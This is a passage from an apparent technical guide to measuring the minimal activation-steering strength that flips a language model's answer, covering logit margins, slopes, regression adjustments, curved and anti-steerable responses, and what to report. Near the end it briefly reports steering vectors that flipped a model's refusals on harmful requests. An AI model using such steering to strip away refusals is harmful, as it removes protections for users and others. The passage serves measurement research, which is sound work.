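| 10 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 21 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 |

Establishing a margin of 15 this way would take almost ten million identical samples. One look at the logits gives the same information.

Suppose two questions have margins of 3 and 15 and the same slope of 0.5, so their thresholds are 6 and 30. If each is sampled 21 times, all the answers match about 36% of the time for the first question and almost always for the second, so both can show 100% agreement. A researcher who took that to mean equal confidence would wrongly attribute the fivefold gap in thresholds to a difference in the direction's effect.

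This affects a lot of items. For the three models that a user's stated opinion moved most, between 175 and 223 of Huang and Zhang's 240 scenarios had full agreement. ("What studies find when they compare confident and uncertain items" covers studies that group items this way.)

### Why stated confidence is a different quantity

Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply, called verbal confidence, is easy to collect, but recent experiments suggest that models compute it separately from the answer.

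Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered Gemma 3 27B towards stating high or low confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Steering worked at the line break just after the answer, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, and at the final token before the confidence rating, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just before the answer, where one would read m0 because the activation there produces the logits for the answer's first token. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

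The 10% figure comes from free-form answers and their token probabilities, so stated confidence might follow the margin more closely on yes/no questions. But Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a similar separation with multiple-choice questions. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran scored each confidence measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. In four models that don't reason before answering, log-probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 at identifying correct answers, while confidence stated in words scored 0.53 to 0.65.

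Stated confidence was better at predicting the later decision to commit or abstain. After Kumaran removed the part it shared with log-probabilities, the remainder still predicted that decision (median 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). Stated confidence can also saturate. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 in more than 98% of cases.

A stated confidence of 90% can't be converted into 2.2 logits and used as m0. It may still be worth recording as a separate predictor, particularly when the steering target is abstention.

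### What happens when the model reasons before answering

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text often determines the answer before the model reaches the answer token. If the reasoning ends with "so the statement is implausible", almost any model will choose "no", however uncertain it was at the start.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not the answer was right. To test the cause, they took reasoning that mentioned the predicted answer, masked each mention, and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141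 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the added confidence therefore came from the model having already written its answer.

*TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that a language model's token confidence spikes, on average, when the final answer first appears in its reasoning.

The answer token's margin can be large even when the model's overall answer is uncertain. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "yes" in 60% of samples and "no" in 40%, and the answer token has a probability of 99.9% each time. The margin at that token is 6.9, but the log-odds of "yes" over all the samples are only 0.4. If the researcher keeps the written reasoning fixed and steers only at the answer token, 6.9 is the right starting margin. It is the wrong one if steering begins with the first word of the reasoning, because steering can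 then change which conclusion the model reaches.

### Steering answers before the chain of thought

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether a model's answer is already set before it writes its reasoning. The study used five instruction-tuned models, from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to Gemma 2 9B, and four yes/no tasks: spotting anachronisms, logical deduction, judging social behaviour, and judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions.

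They computed a direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on questions it went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", measured at the last token before the reasoning. On test questions, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social behaviour. For logical deduction, where reasoning often improved accuracy most, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

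They then added the direction at the layer where it predicted best, at every token the model generated. The strengths ran from 0 to 20 in increments of 2, and each is a multiple of the raw vector, not the length of the added vector. They steered towards "no" on questions the model had correctly answered "yes", and towards "yes" on the others. As a control, they drew a random vector for each of 50 questions, with the same length as the steering direction and at right angles to it.

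The steering direction often flipped answers, and it flipped more of them than the control did in all 20 combinations of model and task. The control's flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce. At high strengths many outputs contained no readable answer. Cox and colleagues left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable answers, so most sweeps ended early.

The gap between the steering direction and the control was widest in the two largest models, because random vectors flipped fewer of their answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that larger models may have sparser features. Larger unsteered margins would also make answers harder to flip with random vectors, and flip rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Their result for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, is also ambiguous. Its answers about anachronisms could be predicted beforehand with an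 AUROC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed them. This may be because the direction had little effect or because the starting margins were large.

The AUROC doesn't settle this, since it depends on how well the direction ranks "yes" answers above "no" answers, not on how many logits separate them. The design also doesn't show where steering acts. Steering continued through the final answer tokens, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, part of the effect may come from pushing those tokens directly rather than changing an earlier commitment.

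### A starting margin for reasoned answers

One option is to measure m0 before the model reasons. Cox and colleagues used a suitable prompt in another test, where they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis followed by the phrase that introduces the answer. The logits of the two options at that point give a margin in a single run.

This margin is informative if the model would give the same answer without its reasoning. In 18 of the 20 combinations, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of a sample of 50 correct answers. But it changed 52% for Gemma 2 9B on the sports task, where an early margin would often favour the wrong answer. On logical deduction, prompting the same model to reason raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so an early margin would not reflect much of the reasoning that produces the answer.

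The other option is to sample many chains of thought without steering. The probability of answer a to question x is its probability after each possible chain r, weighted by how likely the model is to write that chain:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The researcher samples K chains, averages the final probability of each answer across them, and takes the log of the ratio of these averages. Averaging probabilities rather than margins is right here because the chains are random samples of how the model reaches an answer to one question. The two phrasings above were different questions, and averaging their margins cancelled a bias. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes an approximation that takes less compute, keeping only the tokens most relevant to the answer and varying them one at a time. It skips alternatives with a probability below 1%,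 since models often give the chosen token more than 99%.

In Welch and colleagues' experiments, agreement between sampled chains held up better than token probabilities when models reasoned before answering. On a visual mathematics benchmark, with ten samples per question, reasoning raised the ranking score for agreement from 0.345 to 0.684 and lowered the score for the answer's own probability from 0.432 to 0.219. On a pet breed identification task, however, the score for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264. These scores measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they support sampling as a measure of uncertainty but don't show that it predicts steering thresholds.

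Sampling chains also brings back the saturation problem. When each chain ends with a near-certain token, averaging the final probabilities is almost the same as counting answers, and ten chains that all give the same answer establish only that the margin is at least about 1.1. For confident items answered with reasoning, m0 is therefore often known only as a lower bound.

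## Adjusting a threshold for the unsteered margin

A researcher who knows the unsteered margins can adjust the thresholds to account for them. In the following invented data set, a researcher steers one model at one layer, using one direction on five yes/no questions about concept A and another direction on five about concept B.

| Concept | Slope | Unsteered margins | Raw thresholds | Median raw threshold | Normalized threshold |
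|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 |

A's direction removes half as many logits per unit of strength as B's. The median raw thresholds make it look two and a half times as strong because the model barely preferred A's answers before steering, so they flip at lower strengths.

A researcher can correct for the unsteered margin by dividing each threshold by its margin, measuring the slope directly, or including the margin in a regression. All three methods give the right answer here because the data contain no noise and every margin falls linearly. They produce different errors when the data are noisy or the margins don't fall linearly.

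### Dividing the threshold by the margin

The normalized threshold, α*/m0, is the steering strength needed per logit of starting margin. In the linear case, α* = m0/s, so the ratio equals 1/s, and a lower value means a stronger direction.

The ratio is unreliable for small margins. A's least certain question has a margin of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, so its ratio is 2. If the researcher's measurement of that margin is off by 0.3, the ratio could be as high as 5 (for a measured margin of 0.2) or as low as 1.25 (for 0.8). On B's most confident question, which has a margin of 8, the same error would only move the ratio between 0.96 and 1.04.

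Errors of this size are unlikely when the steered and unsteered runs use the same prompt and the researcher saves the logits. They are easy to make when the margin comes from sampled answers, or when the researcher averages the margin over several wordings of the prompt but searches for the threshold with only one.

Averaging the ratios doesn't remove the error. Although the two mistaken margins, 0.2 and 0.8, average to the correct 0.5, the ratios computed from them average to 3.1 instead of 2. Averaging m0/α* is safer, because its values here are 0.2 and 0.8, which average to the true slope of 0.5. Dividing the sum of the thresholds by the sum of the margins also works well. For concept A that gives 12/6 = 2, and an error of 0.3 in one margin changes the result only to 1.9 or 2.1.

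Noise in the measured margin m0 can also produce a false trend. Underestimating m0 raises the ratio α*/m0 and overestimating it lowers the ratio, so the ratio may fall as measured m0 increases even if every item has the same slope. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that uncertain items need more steering per logit of margin.

The measured threshold also contains error, because the researcher tests only some strengths. The grid that Khan and colleagues used has no strengths between 3 and 5 or between 5 and 10, so a researcher using it would record B's thresholds as 3, 5, 5, 10 and 10. B's median ratio would rise from 1 to 1.25 while A's stayed at 2, so B's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2 to 1.6.

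If only a lower bound on the margin is known, dividing the threshold by that bound gives an upper bound on the ratio of threshold to margin. For example, if sampling shows only that the margin is at least 1.1 logits, a threshold of 6 means at most about 5.5 units of strength per logit.

### Measuring the slope from the logits

A researcher can measure the slope without flipping the answer, by recording the margin at several small strengths and fitting a straight line. A larger starting margin raises the whole line without changing its slope, so the slope needs no further adjustment for baseline confidence. For B's most confident question, strengths of −1, 0 and 1 would give margins of 9, 8 and 7, so the slope would be 1. The researcher wouldn't have to steer at a strength of 8, where the output might no longer be coherent.

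In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced a steerability score based on this idea. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions, at seven multiples λ of the steering vector from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiple they averaged the logit difference d(λ), the target answer's logit minus the other answer's. The score is the slope of the least-squares line through the seven averages. Because d has the opposite sign to the margin m, a positive score means steering moves answers towards the target. They used logits rather than probabilities because logits probably respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

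Since the multiples are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope simplifies to:

score = Σ λ d(λ) / Σ λ²

The unsteered run has λ = 0 and drops out of the numerator, so an error in that run alone can't affect the score. An error that shifts the logit difference equally at every strength also cancels. The outermost multiples, −1.5 and 1.5, contribute 64% of the sum of squares, so they have the most influence on the fit. When Tan and colleagues repeated the calculation with other ranges, the overall pattern of steerability changed little.

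Later studies use the same score. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* ranks 36 datasets by it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, apply it to six models and 38 datasets and describe it as measuring responsiveness beyond the model's baseline preference.

That description is right for a straight line, but the score still depends on the unit of strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai steer in multiples of the raw vector, so longer vectors get steeper slopes. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio (correlation 0.76). The ratio has the vector's squared length in its numerator, so length alone could account for part of the correlation. When they checked this on the persona datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, except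 in one of the six models. Dividing each slope by the vector's length would remove the dependence on length.

Fitting a line to averages gives the mean of the individual slopes, provided every question uses the same strengths, but it hides their spread. Tan and colleagues also calculated slopes for single questions and found that they varied widely within a dataset. Some were even negative. ("When steering has a curved, reversed or missing effect" covers these anti-steerable items.)

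In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steer towards one behaviour, such as concision, and use another language model to score each response for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fit a line of score against steering strength to 20 responses, four at each of five strengths, and then average the slopes over up to 96 prompts. The spread of the slopes shows whether the average differs reliably from zero. Each line has its own intercept, which accounts for the prompt's starting score, but a response that already scores close to 4 has little room to rise.

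Some behaviours can be steered more strongly than others before the text degenerates. Ong and colleagues therefore multiply each average slope by the width of the usable range of strengths to get the total change steering can produce. Directions can rank differently by this total than by slope. Suppose the usable strengths run from 0 to 10 for concept A and from 0 to 4 for concept B. Steering can then remove 5 logits of margin for A and 4 for B, although B's direction removes twice as much per unit of strength.

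### Slopes that depend on the answer format

Balancing the answer format removes a preference for "yes" or option A from the starting margin, but the slope may have its own bias. Tan and colleagues found that steering often worked better toward "yes" than "no", or toward one option letter than the other, even though they had randomized the formats when building the vectors. They point out that recalibrating the logits can't solve this problem, because it corrects the starting preference, not the response to steering. A researcher who balances the margin over several formats should therefore also measure the slope in each format.

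In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a measured steering effect comes from the concept rather than the answer letter. They built steering directions from questions about social norms where option A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Then they reassigned the letters without changing the directions. With the original letters, steering moved the margin towards the target label by 4.63 on average, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the target label ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, while the effect on the label's original letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13.

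So a steep slope in one format may mostly reflect a push towards a particular answer letter. None of the adjustments for the starting margin would show this.

### Including the margin in a regression

A regression can compare the concepts while accounting for the margin. Let A equal 1 for concept A's items and 0 for concept B's:

log α* = c + b log m0 + gA

In the linear case, b is 1 and g is the logarithm of the ratio of B's slope to A's. For the invented data, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, so A needs twice as much steering as B at the same margin. If the researcher leaves out log m0, the estimated gap is −0.82, and A appears to need less than half as much steering as B.

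The researcher can fix b at 1 or estimate it from the data. Fixing it gives the same comparison as averaging the logarithms of the normalized thresholds. Estimating it allows the slope to vary with confidence. If steering removes more logits per unit from confident answers, thresholds rise less than proportionally with the margin, and b falls below 1. If this happens in the same way for both concepts, concept B would have lower normalized thresholds merely because its questions have larger margins. A regression that estimates b could account for this difference.

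An estimated b is sensitive to noise, however. Random errors in a predictor flatten the fitted line, so b comes out too small:

estimated b ≈ true b × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true log m0 within each concept, about 0.17 in the invented data, and E is the variance of the measurement errors. If each margin has errors of about 20%, E is 0.04 and the expected b is about 0.8, which shrinks the estimated gap from a factor of 2 to about 1.5. With errors of around 40%, b is about 0.54 and the gap disappears. Larger errors would make A look stronger, as it did before the adjustment.

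Fixing b at 1 avoids this bias if the errors in log m0 average to zero. Researchers can also measure the margin repeatedly to estimate E and correct b. It makes sense to report results with b both fixed and estimated, since a large difference between them points to either noise or a real link between slope and confidence.

A regression on thresholds also has trouble with items that never flip. Khan and colleagues left features that didn't reach the threshold out of their regression. A researcher can keep such items by predicting the margin at every strength instead. *Don't Ask* (2026) does something similar with the numerical ratings models give in self-reports. Its regressions estimate the steering effect in each model and let both the starting rating and that effect vary between conversations. A regression of this kind on margins would give each item its own m0 and slope, whether or not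 its answer flipped.

### When the margins don't overlap

Every margin for concept A is 2 or less and every margin for concept B is 3 or more, so the data fit two explanations equally well. B's direction may be twice as strong as A's, or steering may remove margin twice as fast from any answer with a margin of 3 or more, regardless of concept.

The normalized thresholds and the slopes correctly show that B's answers lose margin faster, but they don't explain why. The regression estimates a gap at equal margins by extrapolating, because no two items from different concepts have equal margins. More items with the same ranges of margins would make the estimate look more precise, but it would still depend on extrapolation.

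Testing new questions with matched margins would distinguish between the explanations. The researcher could use only unsteered runs to find questions about A with margins between 3 and 8, or questions about B with margins between 0.5 and 2. For a question about A with a margin of 4, the answer will flip at a strength of 8 if A's slope is always 0.5, but at a strength of 4 if the slope depends on confidence.

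Such questions may be hard to find when a model is unsure about everything related to a concept. Adding examples to the prompt can move the margin, and in the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, examples don't change the slope. But a researcher who matches margins this way has to check that the slope also stays the same for the questions being tested.

Adjusting a threshold for the unsteered margin requires care, because a change of prompt that shifts the margin may also change how well a given vector works. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors under one prompt, applied them under another, and compared each with a vector extracted under the second prompt. The more the prompts differed in the unsteered logit difference, the worse the transferred vector tended to do, with rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen.

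### Comparing models with different logit scales

Suppose a second model's logits are always twice those of the first. The margins for concept A become 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 and the slope becomes 1, so the raw thresholds stay at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. With greedy decoding, the two models give the same answers at every strength. But normalization gives A a threshold of 2 in the first model and 1 in the second.

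The slope has the same problem, since it doubles when the logits do. So neither number can support a claim that a concept is easier to steer in one model than in another unless the models' logit scales are comparable. The same is true when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because training can change the logit scale.

Comparisons within each model are safer. A's normalized threshold is twice B's in both models because the common factor cancels in the ratio. Dividing a direction's slope by the typical size of the slopes for matched random directions also cancels the factor. The result indicates how much better the direction works than a random one of the same length.

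Ratios within a model also avoid the problem of different units of steering strength. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared the strength needed to reach half of steering's effect in ordinary chat and when the model worked as an agent with tools. The agent setting needed 62% of the chat strength in Gemma-3-12B and 63% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, although the differences in units were 886 and 12.4.

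These half-effect strengths still depend on both the starting margin and the slope, although Pinto tested and rejected three simpler explanations for the shifts, including one based on "baseline alignment".

Different answer formats can also put margins on different scales within a single model. Gao and colleagues score each answer by its average log-likelihood per token, and they compare raw margins only within the same format (letters or written-out answers).

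### Why subtracting the baseline probability is not enough

Another common adjustment subtracts the unsteered probability of the target answer from the steered one. Khan and colleagues apply the same idea to refusal rates by defining their threshold as the strength that adds ten points to the baseline rate. Subtraction removes differences in starting level but not in sensitivity to steering.

The target's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^m). If steering lowers m by s logits per unit of strength, the probability rises at a rate of:

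dp/dα = s × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 when the target has a probability of 1%. The same push in logits therefore has about 25 times the effect on the probability of a tied item. The median items of the two invented concepts show the result at a strength of 1:

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered margin | 1 | 5 |
| Slope | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target probability, unsteered | 26.9% | 0.7% |
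| Target probability at a strength of 1 | 37.8% | 1.8% |
| Rise in probability | 10.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strength needed for a ten-point rise | 0.9 | 2.9 |

After subtracting probabilities, A's direction appears almost ten times as strong as B's, although it pushes half as hard. A also needs only a third as much strength as B for a ten-point rise. Subtracting log-odds instead gives the correct ranking. A researcher who has saved only probabilities can convert them to log-odds, as long as they haven't been rounded to 0% or 100%.

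Rates measured over many prompts have a similar weakness, because an answer affects the rate only when it flips. Pinto examined the ratio of the change in behaviour in the agent setting to the change in chat at the same strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 0.067 at one strength and 1.108 at another. In all five combinations of model and task that Pinto could score, steering appeared more effective in the agent setting than in chat at some strengths and less effective at others. If Pinto had chosen one strength and subtracted the baseline, the choice of strength would have determined the conclusion.

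### What to report for each item

*SteerCheck* (2026) notes that earlier work on evaluating steering calls for measures based on likelihood, standardized comparisons and explicit baselines. For minimal steering strengths, a paper can meet these demands by publishing a row of data for each item, containing:

- the prompt, the original and target answers, the tokens that count towards each, and the answer format;
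- the unsteered margin over the target, how the researchers measured it, and its error if they used samples or several wordings;
- the highest strength tested before the flip and the lowest strength at which the answer flipped, or, for a censored threshold, the largest usable strength;
- the margin at every strength tested, with the fitted slope and the range of strengths used for the fit;
- the same measurements for several matched random directions;
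- whether the output was coherent and contained a readable answer at each strength.

The paper also needs to give the layer, the token positions, the vector's length and the unit of strength, which are usually the same for all items.

The random directions provide a comparison for judging the size of an effect. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the random directions changed the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, while the median side effect that passed the significance test was 0.20 to 0.25 points. For flip rates, Cox and colleagues show a 95% confidence interval at each strength, which reflects how many answers were still readable.

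When a study covers several concepts, plotting the unsteered margins for each one shows readers whether the margins overlap before they reach the adjusted results. The item rows let readers apply a different adjustment from the one the researchers chose. For A's least certain question, a row might list a margin of 0.5 with an error of 0.3, a flip between strengths of 0.9 and 1, and a slope of 0.5 fitted over strengths from −1 to 1. A reader could see that the normalized threshold for this question is unreliable and use the slope instead.

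## When steering has a curved, reversed or missing effect

Dividing a threshold by its margin gives a fair comparison only if the margin falls in a straight line. Suppose instead that steering loses its effect as the strength grows, so that the margin lost at strength α is:

5(1 − exp(−α/5))

This curve starts at a slope of 1 logit per unit of strength and flattens towards a ceiling of 5 logits. An answer flips when the loss equals its unsteered margin, so the threshold is:

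α* = −5 ln(1 − m0/5)

The following illustration applies this one direction to five questions.

| Unsteered margin | Raw threshold | Normalized threshold | Average slope up to the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 4.9 | 19.56 | 3.99 | 0.25 |
| 6 | never flips | none | none |

Every question has the same direction, initial slope and curve, but the normalized thresholds make the direction look almost twice as effective on the question with a margin of 1 as on the one with a margin of 4. This happens because m0/α* measures the average slope between zero and the flip. For the question with a margin of 1, that average covers strengths up to 1.12, where the curve is still steep. For the other, it covers strengths up to 8.05, where each extra unit of strength removes only about 0.2 logits.

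The regression on log m0 doesn't solve the problem either, because no single exponent b fits these thresholds. The exponent is 1.4 between margins of 1 and 4, and 4.4 between margins of 4 and 4.9.

The error reverses if the margin lost grows faster than in proportion to steering strength α. If the loss is 0.1α², answers with margins of 1 and 4 flip at strengths of 3.16 and 6.32. Dividing each threshold by its margin gives 3.16 and 1.58, so the confident question looks twice as responsive even though both follow the same curve. When normalized thresholds rise or fall with confidence, a researcher therefore can't tell from the thresholds alone whether the direction acts differently on confident items or the response is curved.

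### How normalization layers bend the margin

Part of the curvature comes from normalization layers, which rescale an activation to a standard size. A transformer normalizes the activation before each attention and feed-forward step, and again before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered activation at the end of the network as the sum of the unsteered activation, the added vector αv and a remainder R(α). αv reaches the end unchanged because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. R(α) is the total change that steering causes in the later layers' outputs. It stays bounded as α grows because those layers receive normalized activations.

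The last rescaling bends the margin curve but needn't move the threshold. To illustrate, suppose that the later layers don't react at all, that v is at right angles to the unsteered activation, and that normalization simply divides by the activation's length. If the unsteered activation has length L and v has length 1, the margin is:

m(α) = (m0 − sα) / √(1 + α²/L²)

The denominator is always positive, so the margin reaches zero at m0/s, as it does with the straight line, though the rest of the curve differs. At very large strengths the margin levels off at −sL, regardless of the unsteered margin.

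The remainder R(α) can cause the confound. Steering at a middle layer may lower the margin mostly through the later layers, which respond to the concept by promoting the target answer. R(α) is bounded, so this contribution has a maximum, like the 5 logits in the first illustration. The direct contribution of αv is unbounded before the final rescaling and may raise the margin instead.

Suppose the direct contribution adds 0.1 logits of margin per unit of strength to the saturating curve above. The net loss of margin then peaks at about 3.3 logits and declines. A question with a margin of 4 therefore never flips, while one with a margin of 3 flips at a strength of about 6.6 and flips back at about 18.9. Bisection between 0 and 40 would miss that flip, because the first test, at a strength of 20, gives the original answer and the search moves to the upper half. The curves that Bigelow and colleagues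 measured also reversed direction at large strengths.

### When a third answer takes over

A threshold may also be missing even when the margin falls in a straight line, if the target answer has to beat every token in the vocabulary and not just the original answer.

Most tokens first gain probability and then lose it as steering strength grows. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, and where each token peaks depends on the prompt. The target may therefore be the most likely token only within a limited range of strengths, or never.

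Suppose the original answer leads a third token by 6 logits, and each unit of steering reduces the original answer's lead over the target by 1 logit and its lead over the third token by 2. If the target starts 2 logits behind the original answer, it becomes the output at a strength of 2, until the third token passes it at 4. If the target starts 5 logits behind, the third token overtakes the original answer at a strength of 3 and the target never becomes the output, although the margin between the two offered answers, the original and the target, still reaches zero at 5. A researcher who reads only the generated text would record a threshold of 2 for the uncertain item and no threshold for the confident one.

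Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these peaks in real models by tracking the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200 times the raw vector. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. They also sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model to check whether the concept was present. The share of responses with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some settings, though, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

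Some apparent reversals came from judging errors. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards "evil", the share of responses judged evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came mostly from responses with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly accepted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of this early rise. The same mistake would make thresholds too low in any study where a judge decides whether the answer has changed.

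### Answers that recover during a long response

A one-token answer flips at a single position. In a longer response, the model can start with the steered answer and then return to the original one, even though the steering continues.

McKenzie and colleagues studied such recoveries by asking five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off to write that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

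Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and each of the four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The counts include only restarts stated explicitly in the response, so they leave out any unstated return to the question.

The measured threshold therefore depends on which part of the response the researcher scores. An answer may flip in the first sentence at one strength but in the last sentence only at a higher one. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, slightly below the level McKenzie and colleagues calibrated for their main experiment. Weaker steering rarely pushed a response off topic, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive to recover.

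A rate of 3.8% would barely move a median threshold. But when the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic, the share of responses with more than one attempt rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the quality of the first attempts stayed about the same. So a sentence in the prompt could raise a threshold based on the final answer without changing the unsteered margin or how steering affects the first few words. Scoring a short answer at a fixed position avoids this. If the response has to be long, it makes sense to report separate thresholds for the first and last answers.

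### Items that steering pushes the wrong way

On some questions, called anti-steerable, steering widens the margin it is supposed to close. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how common these questions are. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They compared the logit difference between the two answers with and without steering, mostly using a single multiplier on the raw vector.

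The researchers tried seven prompt formats for computing the vectors. On average over the datasets, all seven moved the logits in the intended direction. But the logits moved the other way for about a third of the test items, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. In the worst datasets, the direction of the effect was no more predictable than chance.

An anti-steerable item has no meaningful threshold towards the target. If the margin is 2 and the slope is −0.5, the formula gives α* = −4, so the answer would flip if the researcher steered 4 units *away* from the target. Averaging −4 with ordinary thresholds makes no sense, since thresholds of 4 and −4 would average to zero. Entering the highest strength tested as the threshold is also wrong, because it treats the item as approaching a flip when more steering would have moved it further from one.

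The one-third figure doesn't translate directly into the share of missing thresholds. It includes items where the model already gave the intended answer, so there was no flip to measure. It also describes the effect at only one strength, and on a curved response, a margin that has widened at that strength may narrow again at higher ones.

Braun and colleagues found fewer anti-steerable items in datasets where the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and in datasets where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering direction. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that no single direction represents well. That would explain why one vector can have a positive slope on one question and a negative slope on another, although the evidence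 is correlational.

Choosing a better strength for each prompt doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) set the strength according to the similarity between the steering vector and a concept vector for the prompt. They report a "direction accuracy" of 66% to 78% on ten datasets, about 25 points higher on average than with a standard fixed-strength method. If this is the share of items that moved the intended way, 22% to 34% still didn't. Datasets that received more steering didn't have higher accuracy. This evidence is weak because the paper defines the measure loosely and reports one dataset's accuracy as 72.6% in a table but 56.7% in the text.

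### Items that become incoherent before they flip

Other items move towards the target, but the text breaks down before they reach it. This is more likely to happen to confident items because they need more strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero when they measured the error of real models on a million tokens of web text. If two items have equal slopes, the one with twice the margin needs twice the strength, which raises prediction error by four times as much within the range where the square law holds.

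The thresholds that remain after such losses come mostly from the easier items. For example, a researcher might test two directions on the same five questions and find that the output is coherent up to a strength of 10. Direction A removes 1 logit per unit of strength, and direction B removes 0.5.

| Unsteered margin | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
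| 6 | 6 | above 10 |
| 7 | 7 | above 10 |
| 8 | 8 | above 10 |
| **Median of the flipped items** | **6** | **1.5** |

Direction B is half as strong as direction A, but B looks four times as strong when we compare the median minimal strength needed to flip an answer. The researcher tested both directions on the same five questions, but A flipped all five and B flipped only the two least certain. Because the medians cover different questions, the starting margins no longer cancel out.

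Dividing by the margin would help here because the response is linear, so every flipped item would give the correct slope. It wouldn't help if the response were curved, because the two medians would average over different parts of the curve.

Bodin and colleagues appear to compute their "median lowest flipping dose" over flipped prompts only. They test every whole-number step length up to 8 or 12, depending on the set of prompts. On Alpaca, where the maximum was 8, one vector flipped 97% of Tülu-3-8B's answers and another flipped 3%, yet both have a median of 4. If the median included unflipped prompts, counted as above 8, the second vector's median would be above 8. The table has a dash where a vector flipped nothing.

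The measure can even rank a less effective vector above a more effective one. On two sets of harmful requests, the same two vectors flipped 99% and 1.5% of the refusals, respectively. On one of those sets, the nearly useless vector has a median of 2 and the effective one has a median of 5. Bodin and colleagues also report the share of prompts that flipped and the share that became incoherent first, and they base their main score on the share that flipped.

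### Reading the whole margin curve

A researcher who saves the margin at every strength can find out why an item didn't flip. The margin at the highest usable strength separates the cases:

| Margin at the highest usable strength | Interpretation | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and still falling | Censored threshold | A lower bound on α* |
| Positive and level, or rising again after a fall | The effect has a ceiling below m0 | The greatest loss of margin |
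| Larger than the unsteered margin | Anti-steerable item | The negative slope |

Items that flipped need the curve too, because it reveals whether they flipped back.

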